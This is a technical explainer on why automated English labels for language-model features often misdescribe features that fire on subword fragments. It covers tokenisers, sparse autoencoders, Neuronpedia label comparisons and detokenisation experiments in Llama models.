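# Subword-fragment features in language models and why short English explanations fail on them

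## Tokens, features and automated explanations

Language models read text as tokens, many of which are pieces of words. Some features inside these models respond to such pieces regardless of what the whole word means. For example, Parkhamchuk and Payne found in *Automating interpretability with agents* that feature 36 in a dictionary of features for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, fires on tokens that end in "u", but an automated explainer described it as detecting "short substrings".

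A token is the unit of text a model takes in. It can be a whole word, a piece of a word, a punctuation mark or a few bytes. For each token, the model computes long lists of numbers called activations. A feature is a direction or a single unit in those activations whose strength researchers can measure at each token. Researchers label features in plain English to work out what a model is computing, and a vague or wrong label can mislead anyone who relies on it.

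### How tokenisers cut words

A tokeniser turns a string of characters into tokens from a fixed vocabulary that developers choose before training the model. They typically build the vocabulary with byte-pair encoding, a 1994 compression method that *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted to split words into pieces. Translation systems of the time were limited to 30,000 to 50,000 vocabulary entries and failed on any word outside the list. With pieces of words in the vocabulary, a system could assemble words that were absent from its training data.

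The method first splits every word of the training text into single characters plus an end-of-word mark. It then counts all pairs of neighbouring symbols, merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol wherever it occurs, and repeats. Each merge adds one symbol, so the final vocabulary size is the size of the starting alphabet plus the number of merges, which is the only setting to choose. On a toy dictionary of "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider", the first four merges join "r" to the end-of-word mark, "l" to "o", "lo" to "w", and "e" to the word-final "r". The tokeniser then splits the unseen word "lower" into "low" and "er", as a linguist would.

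Only frequency determines the splits, however, so they are often less tidy. Sennrich and colleagues concede that some of their splits are opaque, with pieces that nobody could translate on their own. Their vocabulary included "safeguar", an intermediate step in building "safeguard" that never occurs by itself in their training text. *Subword-Based Comparative Linguistics across 242 Languages Using Wikipedia Glottosets* (Chelombitko, Hämäläinen and Komissarov, 2026) measured how well the splits follow morphemes, the smallest meaningful parts of words. For English it reports an F1 score of 0.36, against 0.15 for random splits. F1 combines precision and recall and reaches 1 at perfect agreement. The score is better than chance because common strings are often morphemes, but it is still poor. The vocabularies held only 4,096 tokens and the words were all in lower case, so the figure does not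 carry over directly to the much larger vocabularies of commercial models.

The tokeniser of Meta's Llama-2-7b splits "patrolling" into "pat" and "rolling", an example from *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024). The split doesn't fall between "patrol" and "-ing", and both pieces are English words with meanings unrelated to patrolling. The tokeniser splits "Northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". Models can still process these words because their early layers join the pieces into a representation of the whole word, a process called detokenisation.

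The same word can be split differently depending on what comes before it. Most tokenisers attach a space to the word that follows it, so a word after a space and the same word after a quotation mark are different strings. Land and Meister (2026), in *Explicit Boundary Markers for Subword Vocabularies*, give the example of "together", which can be one token with the space and two, "to" and "gether", without it. In OpenAI's cl100k vocabulary, which GPT-4 uses, they counted 5,178 words that are one token in one form and several in the other. Capitalisation adds more forms, so a common word may have up to six entries: lower case, title case and full capitals, each with and without the space. Each entry has its own embedding, the vector that the model looks up for a token, and training adjusts that vector only when that exact form appears.

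Capitalisation also changes where a tokeniser splits a word. Feucht and colleagues point out that Llama-2 splits "Hawaii" into two tokens ("Hawai", "i") but "hawaii" into four ("ha", "w", "ai", "i"). *Attention is Case-Sensitive* (2026) reports that Gemma-2 splits "Unbelievably" into "Un", "bel", "iev" and "ably", but "UNBELIEVABLY" into "UN", "BEL", "IEV", "AB" and "LY". Llama-3 splits the same two strings into three and six tokens respectively. In *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*, Rabe, Clymo and Dong (2026) listed variants of "strawberry" with different spacing, capitals and adjoining punctuation, and found that GPT-4's tokeniser needs 22 distinct tokens to cover them.

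A typo can also split a word into fragments. In an example from *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025), "young" is a single token, but "youneg" becomes "you" and "neg", which have unrelated uses elsewhere. *TokSuite* (2025) compares tokenisers on noisy text such as "doctro" for "doctor". It reports that tokenisers that keep whole words as single tokens tend to be affected more by such errors, because one wrong character can split a familiar word into unfamiliar parts.

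### Neurons, superposition and sparse autoencoders

A neuron is a single unit of the model that outputs one number per token. Neurons are the obvious place to look for features, but many are hard to describe because they are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages that browsers send to web servers) and Korean text.

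One likely cause is superposition. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), small networks trained on artificial data learned to represent more features than they had dimensions when each feature was rarely active. Each feature has its own direction, which is a weighted combination of neurons, and features seldom interfere with each other because few are active at once. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) states the condition as having far fewer active features than neurons and far fewer neurons than features. When features outnumber neurons, some neurons must contribute to several features.

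Superposition is not the only reason a neuron may respond to unrelated contexts. Bricken and colleagues consider a model with one neuron, which is either on or off, and four equally common contexts A, B, C and D, each followed by its own next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and otherwise guesses among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. The mixed neuron therefore gives better predictions, even if A and B have nothing in common.

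A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train on a model's activations in order to recover the separate directions. Its first half encodes an activation vector **x** of length n as a much longer list of feature strengths **f**, and its second half decodes that list back into an approximation of **x**. In the notation of Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*:

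$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{enc})$$

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}}(\mathbf{f}) = W_{dec}\,\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}_{dec}$$

The matrices W and the offsets **b** come from training. Each column of W_dec is one direction in the dictionary, and the decoder adds up these columns, each weighted by its strength in **f**. Since **f** has many more entries than **x**, the network could reproduce **x** in many useless ways. The result is worth interpreting because nearly all entries of **f** must be zero for any given token.

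There are several ways to impose this. Bricken and colleagues used for σ a function that sets negative values to zero, and added a penalty on the total strength of the features. Other designs keep only the K strongest. Gemma Scope, the family of dictionaries to which feature 36 belongs, has a learned threshold for each feature: a value above the threshold passes unchanged, and anything below becomes zero. Its training minimises

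$$\lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert \mathbf{f} \rVert_0$$

where the first term is the squared error of the reconstruction, the second counts the active features, and λ sets the price of each one.

Neither term in the objective measures meaning. Activating one more feature improves the objective whenever it lowers the squared error by more than λ. If the model's activations differ systematically between tokens that end in "u" and tokens that do not, a direction for that difference can be a good dictionary entry, even if it doesn't match what a person would call a concept.

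### How the automated pipeline works

Gemma Scope alone contains more than 30 million features, too many for anyone to read through by hand. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) built an open-source pipeline that uses language models to explain features, at an estimated cost of 200 dollars per million explanations.

The pipeline first runs the model and its SAE over 10 million tokens of web text and records where each feature fires. For each feature, it then picks 40 passages of 32 tokens in which the feature is active. Picking only the passages with the strongest activations leads to specific descriptions that miss the weaker cases, while sampling from the whole range of strengths can lead to descriptions too broad to be useful.

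EleutherAI, the research group behind the pipeline, described an early version in July 2024. That version put double angle brackets around the active tokens. In one feature's examples, the brackets surrounded "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", so a reader can easily see that the feature responds to idioms. The explainer, a large language model, receives the marked passages with the activation strengths and writes a short description. For a feature active on "retreat", "go back to" and "regression", among others, it described the active tokens as prepositions and verbs of directional movement, often with a sense of return or reversal.

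Brackets show the borders of the active token, but the explainer's own tokeniser splits the rest of the text. Paulo and colleagues used a Llama model to explain features of Gemma 2, and these two model families split many words differently. The explainer therefore has no information about where Gemma's tokeniser split the unmarked words. This hardly matters for a feature about idioms, but it matters for a word-piece feature like number 36, because the unmarked words are its natural contrast cases.

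In the last step another model, the scorer, receives the description and some further passages, and has to predict the feature's behaviour from the description alone. Three scores are in common use:

- Simulation asks the scorer to predict the strength of the feature at every token. The score is the correlation between predicted and true strengths. It goes back to work of 2023 in which GPT-4 explained the neurons of GPT-2, and it is expensive: EleutherAI counted about 24,000 prompt tokens for five examples, against fewer than 800 for either of the other two scores.
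- Detection asks which whole passages activate the feature. EleutherAI used 50 activating passages, spread evenly over the range of strengths, and 20 random ones in which the feature stays inactive.
- Fuzzing asks which passages carry correct marks. All of them activate the feature, but in some the brackets surround the wrong tokens. EleutherAI marked 50 passages correctly and 20 incorrectly.

A high score shows that one language model, given the description, could sort one sample of text. How much more it shows depends largely on the counterexamples. EleutherAI illustrates the problem with a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word stop" is too broad because it covers many false cases along with all the true ones, while "stop after don't" is too narrow because it misses the cases after "won't". Random counterexamples seldom contain "stop", so they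 rarely reveal that the first description is too broad. For this reason, the pipeline in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds harder counterexamples, which are passages where the feature is inactive but another with a similar decoder direction fires. It also has two models write descriptions and test each other's.

Detection and fuzzing scores are most informative when compared. A description that names the right tokens but misses the context can score well on fuzzing and noticeably worse on detection, especially if the tokens are common. Paulo and colleagues treat this gap as a sign that the scorer is right for the wrong reason. The gap is harder to interpret for fragment features. Even a correct description such as "tokens ending in u" may produce it, because marking shows where a token ends, while an unmarked passage has no visible token boundaries. On inspection,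 EleutherAI also found that its fuzzing scorers failed to reject wrongly marked passages, even though the wrong marks were on random tokens.

A low score is also ambiguous, because the feature may have no simple description, the explainer may have missed the description, or the scorer may have failed to apply it. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* criticizes explanation-based scoring for not separating these causes. Parkhamchuk and Payne found that careful descriptions by human experts scored below the automated ones. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) add that automated explanations tend to be too broad and to ignore polysemanticity.

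All three scores concern only the text on which a feature fires, and an explanation can describe that text accurately without describing the feature's effect on the model's output. *A Weight-Based OOC Explanation of SAE Features* (2026) treats explaining where a feature fires as half of the problem at most. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 that makes the model produce words about reputation but has no simple description in terms of input. Its detection score was 0.6.

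### Fragment, lexical and semantic features

A fragment is a token, or a short run of characters inside a token, that makes up only part of a word. A fragment feature fires on fragments of many words that do not share a meaning. It can look polysemantic to anyone who searches its examples for a common topic, but feature 36 follows a single spelling rule. No one has reported a single rule for the polysemantic neuron that fires on citations, dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

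A lexical feature fires in response to the form of the text, meaning particular tokens, spellings or positions in a word. The token can be a whole word or a fragment, so a feature that fires on "doctor" but not on "physician" is lexical. A semantic feature responds to meaning, so it still fires when the wording changes. It would fire on both words, and ideally on a paraphrase such as "the woman who took out my appendix".

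Many features probably lie between these two extremes. The prefix "glyco-" has both a fixed spelling and a meaning, since glycogen, glycolysis and glycoproteins all have to do with sugars. A feature that fires on "glyco" in these words could be tracking the letters, the chemistry or both, and a list of its strongest examples will not show which. Ordinary suffixes raise the same difficulty. Sennrich and colleagues cite "sweetish", which a translator can translate into German piece by piece because "-ish" adds the same meaning to many words. Position can matter as much as spelling. Land and Meister note that "ing" at the end of a word often means something different from "ing" in the middle of one. EleutherAI's "stop" feature belongs somewhere in the middle of the range, because it fires only on one particular word with a negation in front of it.

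EleutherAI tests for lexical features, which fire on particular tokens regardless of the surrounding text. It selects features whose top 80 per cent of activations involve at most twenty different tokens, inserts each of those tokens into a string of 19 random ones, and checks whether the feature still fires. A substantial share of features in the early layers of GPT-2 passed.

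## Inspecting single features: what fires on word pieces

The simplest way to study a fragment feature is to look at where it fires and which next tokens it makes more likely. Neuronpedia, a public website with pages for the features and neurons of many open models, is a convenient place to do this. Its pages have labels written by language models or uploaded by visitors. Many also give the feature's density, the share of tokens on which it fires, and list the next tokens it promotes or suppresses most. The usual way to compute these lists is to multiply the feature's output direction by the matrix that turns the model's final activations into a score for every token in the vocabulary. This ignores what later layers do with the feature, so the lists are more reliable for features near the end of the model.

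Many of the machine labels come from Neuronpedia's *oai_token-act-pair* method, which reuses OpenAI's code for explaining neurons. Users can choose among many explainer models, and the choice can change the label. For one feature of Gemma-2B, GPT-4o-mini's label mentioned "economic agreements or negotiations", while GPT-4o's mentioned "names of places or locations".

The word pieces that activate a fragment feature may share a spelling, a position in the word, or a subject, or they may have no known common property.

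### A shared spelling

Feature 20251 belongs to a dictionary for layer 2 of GPT-2 small. On Neuronpedia, GPT-3.5-turbo labelled it "words ending in 'u'" and GPT-4o-mini labelled it "occurrences of the letter 'u'". Neither label can be literally right, because the feature fires on only 0.027% of tokens, or about one in 3,700, and the word "you" alone is far more common than that in English.

The promoted next tokens suggest a narrower rule. They include "pport", "seless", "cci", "igi", "isine" and "awei", which complete "Support", "useless", "Gucci", "Luigi", "cuisine" and "Huawei". In each case the piece before the cut ends in "u", so the feature probably fires on tokens that end in "u" in the middle of a word. This rule is inferred from the feature's output, but it fits the low density much better than either label does. It would also fit in a short label. Both explainers identified the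 right letter but described words or letters instead of tokens.

On Neuronpedia, GPT-3.5-turbo described a layer 0 feature of the same model as firing on words with the suffix "-ially". GPT-4o-mini's label adds a second ending, "inx", which is unrelated in meaning to "-ially" and shares only the letter "i" with it. If the second label is right, the feature follows two spelling rules, and someone who trusted the first label wouldn't think to look for the other.

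Explainer models sometimes produce labels that differ on whether a feature depends on spelling. On Neuronpedia, Gemini 2.0 Flash labels feature 6279 in layer 11 of Llama-3.1-8B "th", while o4-mini describes it as responding to pieces from the inside of longer words, and not to small standalone words or common affixes. The feature's density is 0.023%, which is too low for it to fire on every "th", because "the" is among the most common words in English. Each label may capture half of the rule, in which case the feature fires on "th" as a separate token inside a long word.

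### A shared position in the word

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite labels feature 42297, from layer 10 of Gemma-2-27B, "partially word fragments". In the other label on Neuronpedia, o4-mini more specifically describes the feature as firing on pieces that begin a word, meaning the first token after a space. The feature most suppresses the tokens " which", " with", " when" and " in", all with a leading space. None of these can directly follow the first piece of an unfinished word, which favours o4-mini's label.

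Other details fit less well. The feature fires on about one token in 1,600. The first pieces of split words are surely more common than that in a large collection of web text, code and scientific papers. The promoted tokens include the French words " pistolet", " plomb" and " avocat" and the beginnings of Spanish or Portuguese words, such as " camiset" and " anún". These have a leading space too, so they can't finish a word either. Perhaps the feature is restricted to certain languages or contexts that neither label covers. Layer 10 is also early enough in the model that the promoted tokens may mean little.

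A feature in layer 30 of Gemma-2-9B shows how a feature that responds to a position within a word can be mistaken for one about a topic. Neuronpedia has three labels for it, each from a different explainer. GPT-4o-mini's label describes terms for medical conditions, treatments and biological processes. Gemini 2.0 Flash's label is "First part of unusual words". Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's label only lists eight words, including "chemoprophylaxis" and "Cyclamate" but also "Lehmann", "indemnification" and "surfworks". All eight words are unusual, but the medical label covers only some of them.

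The medical label looked plausible because medical writing is full of rare words, which tokenisers tend to split. A feature that fires on the first pieces of split words will therefore fire often in medical text, even if it has nothing to do with medicine. This one fires on 6.7% of all tokens, which is very frequent for a feature about medicine and more plausible for one about split words in general.

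A feature can even depend on position within a single character. The tokeniser that Bricken and colleagues used splits many Arabic letters into two tokens of one byte each. One feature in their small model typically fired only on the second token of such a letter, and another fired on the first. Both are specific to Arabic and related scripts, so a label such as "Arabic text" would fit either one without distinguishing them.

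Some position features respond to the ends of words rather than the beginnings. GPT-4-turbo described neuron 516 in layer 2 of GPT-2 small as responding to word endings, and the neuron's label on Neuronpedia lists nine of them: "ive", "rum", "ants", "es", "cle", "al", "ade", "act" and "ality". Some of these are real suffixes, while others, such as "rum" and "cle", are fragments left when the tokeniser split a word. The label gives no rule for which endings activate the neuron, so it is little help in predicting others.

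### A shared subject

Feature 1264 in layer 11 of Llama-3.1-8B has two labels on Neuronpedia. One is "biochemistry". The other describes early pieces of biomedical words that are common Greek or Latin prefixes, with "glyco-", "lipo-", "phospho-" and "myo-" as examples. Only the first label implies that the feature also fires on "enzyme" and "blood sugar". The tokens the feature promotes don't help decide between the labels, because they include " socially" and " Kay" along with " iod", and the feature barely raises any of their scores.

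Labels for other scientific features divide along the same line:

- For feature 6039 in layer 24 of Gemma-2-2B, Gemini 2.0 Flash produced both labels on Neuronpedia, using two different labelling methods. One is a list of scientific affixes, including "-omics", "bio-", "iso-" and "pyro-". The other is the word "end".
- For feature 5788 in layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B, one label on Neuronpedia names the prefix "ex" in medical or experimental contexts, and the other names scientific terminology, particularly from genetics and molecular biology.
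- For feature 102004 in layer 10 of Gemma-2-27B, the choice on Neuronpedia is between "multi-lingual word endings and roots" and Latin or Greek roots that mark academic writing. The second label gives "form-" and "te-" among its examples, which begin plenty of everyday words.

The last of these comes from the same dictionary as feature 42297 and also suppresses short function words, in this case " a", " what", " of" and " it". The suppression would fit a feature for unfinished words as well as it would fit one for an academic subject.

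One feature in Gemma-3-27B is better evidence for a shared subject. It comes from the family of dictionaries announced in Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), and it fires on pieces such as "wydd", "pen", "fry", "achta" and "Ya", which have no spelling in common. The passages around them are about the Breton Wikipedia, a Welsh verse form, the place name Cwm Hyfryd and Irish harpers. One passage quotes the Isle of Man's Latin motto, which a rule about Celtic letter patterns wouldn't cover. The promoted tokens include "Cym" (as in Cymru, the Welsh name for Wales), "Gael" and "Ireland".

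The label field for this feature on Neuronpedia contains the explainer's long working notes, which repeatedly mention "Celtic languages and culture". The notes contain two mistakes that don't affect this broad label. The explainer counted "Cym" among the tokens the feature fires on, although it appears only in the list of tokens the feature promotes, and it mistook the Breton words "Kenavo", "Ya" and "Nann" for Welsh.

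The notes also show that the explainer rejected the label "wydd, Cym, Gael" as "less of a semantic explanation". It had been instructed to give a specific pattern in three to 20 words. An explainer that favors meaning over form will name a subject whenever the fragments suggest one. This probably produced the right label for the Celtic feature, but it would also produce "biochemistry" for a feature that responds only to a handful of Greek prefixes.

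### No evident link

For some units, nobody has proposed a rule that covers the fragments. Two neurons in GPT-2 small are good examples because both language models and human visitors have described them on Neuronpedia. Neuron 1380 in layer 6 has five human labels, and neuron 2279 in layer 11 has one. The table compares them with two other units on Neuronpedia from layer 6 of the same model, neuron 1624 and feature 4685, which comes from a dictionary that OpenAI trained. GPT-4-turbo wrote all four machine labels.

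| Unit | Human labels | Machine label |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1380, layer 6 | "bellig or break"; "words implying movement, especially violent"; three longer lists that add "across" and mention hyphens or dashes | "partial or fragmented words and phrases in various contexts" |
| Neuron 2279, layer 11 | "Volstead"; "LaV" and "Fin" in "LaVoy Finicum"; "Wil" in "Wilbur"; people or things described negatively | "parts of compound words or fragments that form part of a larger word" |
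| Neuron 1624, layer 6 | "-s and -es endings of plural nouns"; words about composition or relation | "groups of letters often found within common noun or verb forms" |
| Feature 4685, layer 6 | "CRI" in "SUBSCRIBE"; "cha" in German words ending in "-schaft"; "pl" in "whitesplaining" | the characters that form "SUBSCRIBE" |

The human labels for neuron 1380 are mostly lists. One person proposed a theme, violent movement. It fits "break" and "belligerent" but not "way" or "clear", which appear in one of the lists. Hyphens might connect "across" and "break", but "belligerent" has none. A list is still useful because anyone can check whether the neuron fires on "bellig", but it gives no way to predict what else the neuron will fire on.

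The machine labels for neurons 1380 and 2279 fit a great many neurons and don't distinguish these two from each other. Neuronpedia's label for neuron 1460 in layer 11, "letters or syllables within words rather than whole words", is just as general. Another Neuronpedia label, about partial or full words "with a value of 1 or higher", is even less informative. The value is presumably the activation strength in the explainer's prompt, in which case the label describes the format of the examples rather than the neuron.

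Specific labels can be wrong too. One Neuronpedia label for neuron 635 in layer 6 lists "impro", "unk", "Ex", "Rite", "El", "able", "odd" and "rel". GPT-4-turbo's explanation for the same neuron was "two-letter combinations" within longer words, but only "Ex" and "El" in that list have two letters.

Neuron 1624 shows that a feature can follow a rule even when its machine label is vague. Two people independently noticed plural endings, while GPT-4-turbo described only "groups of letters". Feature 4685 may be similar. Its machine label covers only the most obvious word, and its human label lists three pieces that seem unrelated, but each comes right after an "s": "SUBS" before "CRI", "s" before "cha", and "whites" before "pl". Neither label mentions this. Many other pieces also follow an "s", so this can't be the whole rule, but it would be natural to test.

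### Surveys of neurons

Single pages can't show how common each kind is. In 2023, before large collections of dictionaries were available, two research groups surveyed neurons more systematically.

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) examines seven models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. It uses sparse probes, which are simple classifiers limited to a small, fixed number of neurons. When that number is one, the probe identifies the neuron that best predicts a given property of the text.

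In one experiment, they looked for neurons that respond to each of 21 compound terms, such as "prime factors" and "social security", whose two words mean something different together than apart. The counterexamples were pairs with only one of the two words, so a neuron that responded only to "factors" would fail. For every term, they found many individual neurons that distinguished it from the counterexamples almost perfectly.

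When the researchers ran the same neurons over a much larger body of text, they found that the neurons also fired on a huge variety of unrelated n-grams (runs of n consecutive tokens). Neuron 111 in layer 1 of the smallest model looked like a detector for the mathematical term "prime factors", but it also fires on "International Coven", presumably the start of the legal term "International Covenant".

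Gurnee and colleagues argue that the model can tolerate this because it combines several such neurons. They found three neurons in one layer that all fire on "social security" but otherwise tend to fire on different things. Each responds more strongly to some other inputs than to "social security", but their sum separates the phrase almost perfectly from every other token combination observed. This method suits n-grams well because only one sequence of a given length can end at any one token, so two n-grams of the same length never activate the same neuron at the same time. Even an accurate label for one of these neurons therefore describes only part of the group that represents the phrase.

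The other survey, *Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023), covered Meta's OPT models, from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. Inactive neurons in these models output exactly zero, so the researchers didn't need to choose a threshold for counting a neuron as active. They ran more than five million tokens through the models and focused on the first half of the layers.

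They called a neuron a token detector if it passed three steps:

1. Between one and five tokens account for at least 95% of the neuron's activations.
2. Among these, the researchers keep only tokens on which the neuron fires at least 95% of the time they appear.
3. The tokens that remain still account for at least 95% of the activations.

The largest model had 5,351 token detectors. Most responded to variants of one word that differed in capitals, a leading space or grammatical form. One detector responds to "school", "School", "schools", "schooling" and "chool", which is left over when the tokeniser splits off the first letter. This neuron is lexical, and "the word school in any form" describes it well, because even the fragment belongs to the same word as the other tokens. For sequences of two or three tokens, Voita and colleagues again found more specialised neurons in larger models.

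More than 80% of the detectors push the model's activations away from the tokens that trigger them. The "school" detector lowers the scores of "school" and its variants and raises those of "girl", "boy" and "district". A list of the tokens this neuron promotes would suggest a semantic feature about education, although it fires on a single word.

The two results are compatible. A neuron that fires only on five unrelated tokens could have passed the OPT test, but most groups in that survey contained related tokens, which is some evidence that arbitrary combinations are uncommon among neurons with very few triggers. However, the test excludes neurons that have many triggers or respond to a token only in certain contexts, and these were the neurons that were so mixed in Pythia. Neither survey counted fragment features separately, so neither establishes how common any of the four kinds is.

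### Similar strings, different rules

Base64 writes arbitrary data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols that looks like noise to a reader. The smallest dictionary that Bricken and colleagues trained on their one-layer model had 512 features, and a single one seemed to fire on every token of such strings. In the next dictionary, which had 4,096 features, three features together covered these tokens.

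Two of the base64 features were fairly easy to tell apart, since one fired mainly on letters and the other on digits. Both predicted more base64, but the digit feature gave much less support to a digit as the next token. The researchers traced this to the tokeniser, which would have merged two neighbouring digits such as "8" and "9" into the single token "89". A single-digit token is therefore a sign that the next character is not a digit, even in a random string, and the feature reflected this effect of tokenisation.

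The third feature had no obvious rule. A clue came from one of the tokens that activated it most strongly, "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces. The researchers then decoded the strongest examples for all three features. Only the third feature's examples contained stretches that decode to readable characters, so the third feature responds to base64 that encodes text.

The label "base64 strings" would have been correct for all three features, but it would have hidden both differences between them. An explainer that reads the raw characters is unlikely to find the third feature's rule, because the property the examples share appears only after decoding. If the researchers had only read the examples, they could reasonably have filed the third feature under "no evident link".

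### Where inspection goes wrong

A feature's strongest activations can make it seem simpler than it is. When Gurnee and colleagues collected the top 20 examples for neuron 111 from 10 billion tokens of text, 16 of them were the piece "he" in German words that begin with "Schönhe", such as "Schönheit" (beauty). Anyone who saw only that list would think the neuron followed one simple rule about a German word, and would not think of "prime factors".

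The obvious remedy is to sample weaker activations too, but this takes time. For human ratings, Bricken and colleagues divided each unit's range of activation strengths into 11 equal bands and judged examples from each band separately. This was so slow that they covered only 162 features and neurons. Examples from the stronger bands matched the proposed interpretations better than those from the weaker bands.

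Summary statistics can also miss part of what a neuron responds to. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 score above 0.95. Titles made up less than half of its activations by raw count, and the rest were section headings. Headings are so rare among random tokens that they hardly affected the score.

The labels are often unchecked. None of those in the table, machine or human, has an explanation score. For neuron 7 in layer 0 of GPT-2 small, Neuronpedia has two unscored labels: one about parts of words and syllables in names and uncommon terms, and another, from GPT-5, about accented letters, special symbols and foreign scripts. Both may be partly right, since tokenisers tend to split foreign names, which often contain accents.

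Finally, the fragments that a feature fires on may be linked by something outside them. Feature 8637 in the last layer of Gemma-2-2B comes from a transcoder, a dictionary trained to predict a layer's output from its input. Its two labels on Neuronpedia are "character sequences and stems that are parts of words" and "Text snippets". The ten tokens it promotes most all begin with "e" ("ech", "eler", "ej", "epro", "eb", "e", "ele", "etype", "ep" and "eche"). Because this is the last layer, the list is close to the feature's effect on the output. The fragments may well have nothing in common except that the next letter is likely to be an "e".

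## Experiments on the model: how word pieces are joined into words

A list of the fragments that activate a feature doesn't show whether the model uses that feature. To investigate this, researchers have studied what a model does with the pieces of a word and which steps it needs to interpret the whole word.

### From "pat" and "rolling" to "patrolling"

A language model represents each token as a vector of activations, called its hidden state, and every layer adds to this vector. In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, then a feed-forward network, which contains the neurons, processes each token separately. The models in this section process text from left to right, so a token's hidden state can't contain information about later tokens.

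When Llama-2-7b processes "pat", the first piece of "patrolling", the word is still ambiguous, because "pat" could be a complete word or the start of several others. The model has both pieces only at "rolling". To represent the whole word there, it has to bring information about "pat" forward and then replace the meaning of "rolling" with that of "patrolling". No one has published a trace of this word, but experiments on the same model support both steps.

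Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, credit the term "detokenisation" to Elhage and colleagues (2022), who built models with a modified activation function to make neurons easier to interpret. Elhage and colleagues found neurons in the early layers that respond to a word once its last piece has arrived. One responded to "Libertarian", which their tokeniser split into "Libert" and "arian". Feucht and colleagues mention similar neurons for the names of famous people and for commands in LaTeX, a typesetting language.

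Neurons in the late layers did the reverse and helped the model write a word out in pieces. One fired on "st" and raised the score of "rag" as the next token, which the model needs to write "straggler". Neither the meaning of "rag" nor that of "straggler" explains why the neuron fires on "st", and its purpose is clear only from the token it promotes.

These findings came mostly from reading examples of text that make single neurons fire. Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) point out in *From Tokens to Words* that this early evidence for detokenisation consisted of case studies. Later work tested the idea on thousands of words.

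### Erasure at the last token

Feucht and colleagues expected the last token of a name or a split word to hold information about the tokens before it. For example, the hidden state of "Wars" in "Star Wars" might contain a record of "Star". To test this, they used 428,000 tokens of mixed text to train linear probes that read the whole hidden state instead of a few neurons. Each probe was trained to use the hidden state at one layer to identify the token at one nearby position, from three positions back to one position ahead.

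They then tested the probes on 5,063 factual prompts that Llama-2-7b completed correctly. On most tokens, the probes could still identify the current and previous tokens after many layers. On the last token of the prompt's subject, their accuracy at identifying both that token and the ones before it dropped sharply in the early layers. The same pattern appeared on multi-token words from 500 Wikipedia articles, and in Llama-3-8b on factual prompts.

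The researchers interpret this erasure as a by-product of detokenisation: the model overwrites the pieces when it forms the word. To find other sequences that the model treats this way, they defined an erasure score for a sequence of n tokens from position p to position q:

$$\psi = \frac{\delta(q,0) + \sum_{t=p}^{q}\big[\,w(t,-1)\,\delta(t,-1) + w(t,-2)\,\delta(t,-2)\,\big]}{2n+1}$$

Here a probe reads position t and predicts the token at position t + i, and δ(t, i) is the drop from layer 1 to layer 9 in the probability it gives to the correct token. The weight w is 1 if that token is in the sequence and −1 if it is outside. A sequence scores highly when information about its own tokens disappears while information about neighbouring tokens remains.

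Llama-2 splits both "dramatic" and "twists" into multiple tokens. In a passage about the jazz pianist Thelonious Monk, the two words scored 0.582 and 0.555. Over 500 Wikipedia articles, the method recovered about 1,800 sequences for Llama-2-7b, of which 44.9% were multi-token words or named entities. Its recall was below 2%, so it missed nearly all the others. For Llama-3-8b, only about 5% of the recovered sequences were multi-token words or named entities. Others were phrases such as "gold medalists", perhaps because this model's vocabulary is four times larger, so fewer words need joining.

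The score is therefore a poor detector of words. The drop in probe accuracy still shows that a linear probe can no longer recover the pieces, although the information could survive in another form. It also suggests that features that depend on the identity of a word's last piece should be easier to find in early layers. Subject tokens in other positions did not show this drop, so features that fire on the first pieces of words could plausibly persist into much later layers. One example may be the feature for first pieces of unusual words in layer 30 of Gemma-2-9B, though Feucht and colleagues tested only Llama models.

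### Reading the whole word back

Erasure shows that information disappears from the last token, but not what replaces it. Kaplan and colleagues looked directly for the whole word at the last token, again mainly in Llama-2-7b.

The first experiment tested whether the model distinguishes real words from meaningless combinations of pieces. The non-words were made by shuffling the pieces of 10,000 words of two to four tokens, keeping typical endings such as "ing" at the end. A classifier then used the hidden state of the last token to tell words from non-words. Its accuracy was near chance in the first layers but reached 89% at layer 13. With the second-to-last token of longer words, it reached only 61%. If the classifier merely recognised pieces that often occur together, the second-to-last token should have worked much better.

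The next experiment used words that have their own token. The researchers split these artificially, for instance "cats" into "ca" and "ts", and compared the hidden state of the last piece with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary. At layer 15, the original word's embedding was the closest in more than 80% of cases. For 93.2% of the words, the original word's embedding was the closest in at least one layer. When a random typo caused the split, the model still recovered about 40% of the words.

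Words that the tokeniser always splits have no embedding of their own for comparison. For these, Kaplan and colleagues copied the hidden state of the last piece into a new prompt, in place of a word that the model was asked to repeat. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out all the original pieces in 64% of cases, although it had never received such a vector as input during training. For 22.6% of the words, no layer's vector worked. The researchers suggest that the model may not have these words in its internal lexicon. The model could also have some of them and still fail the repetition task.

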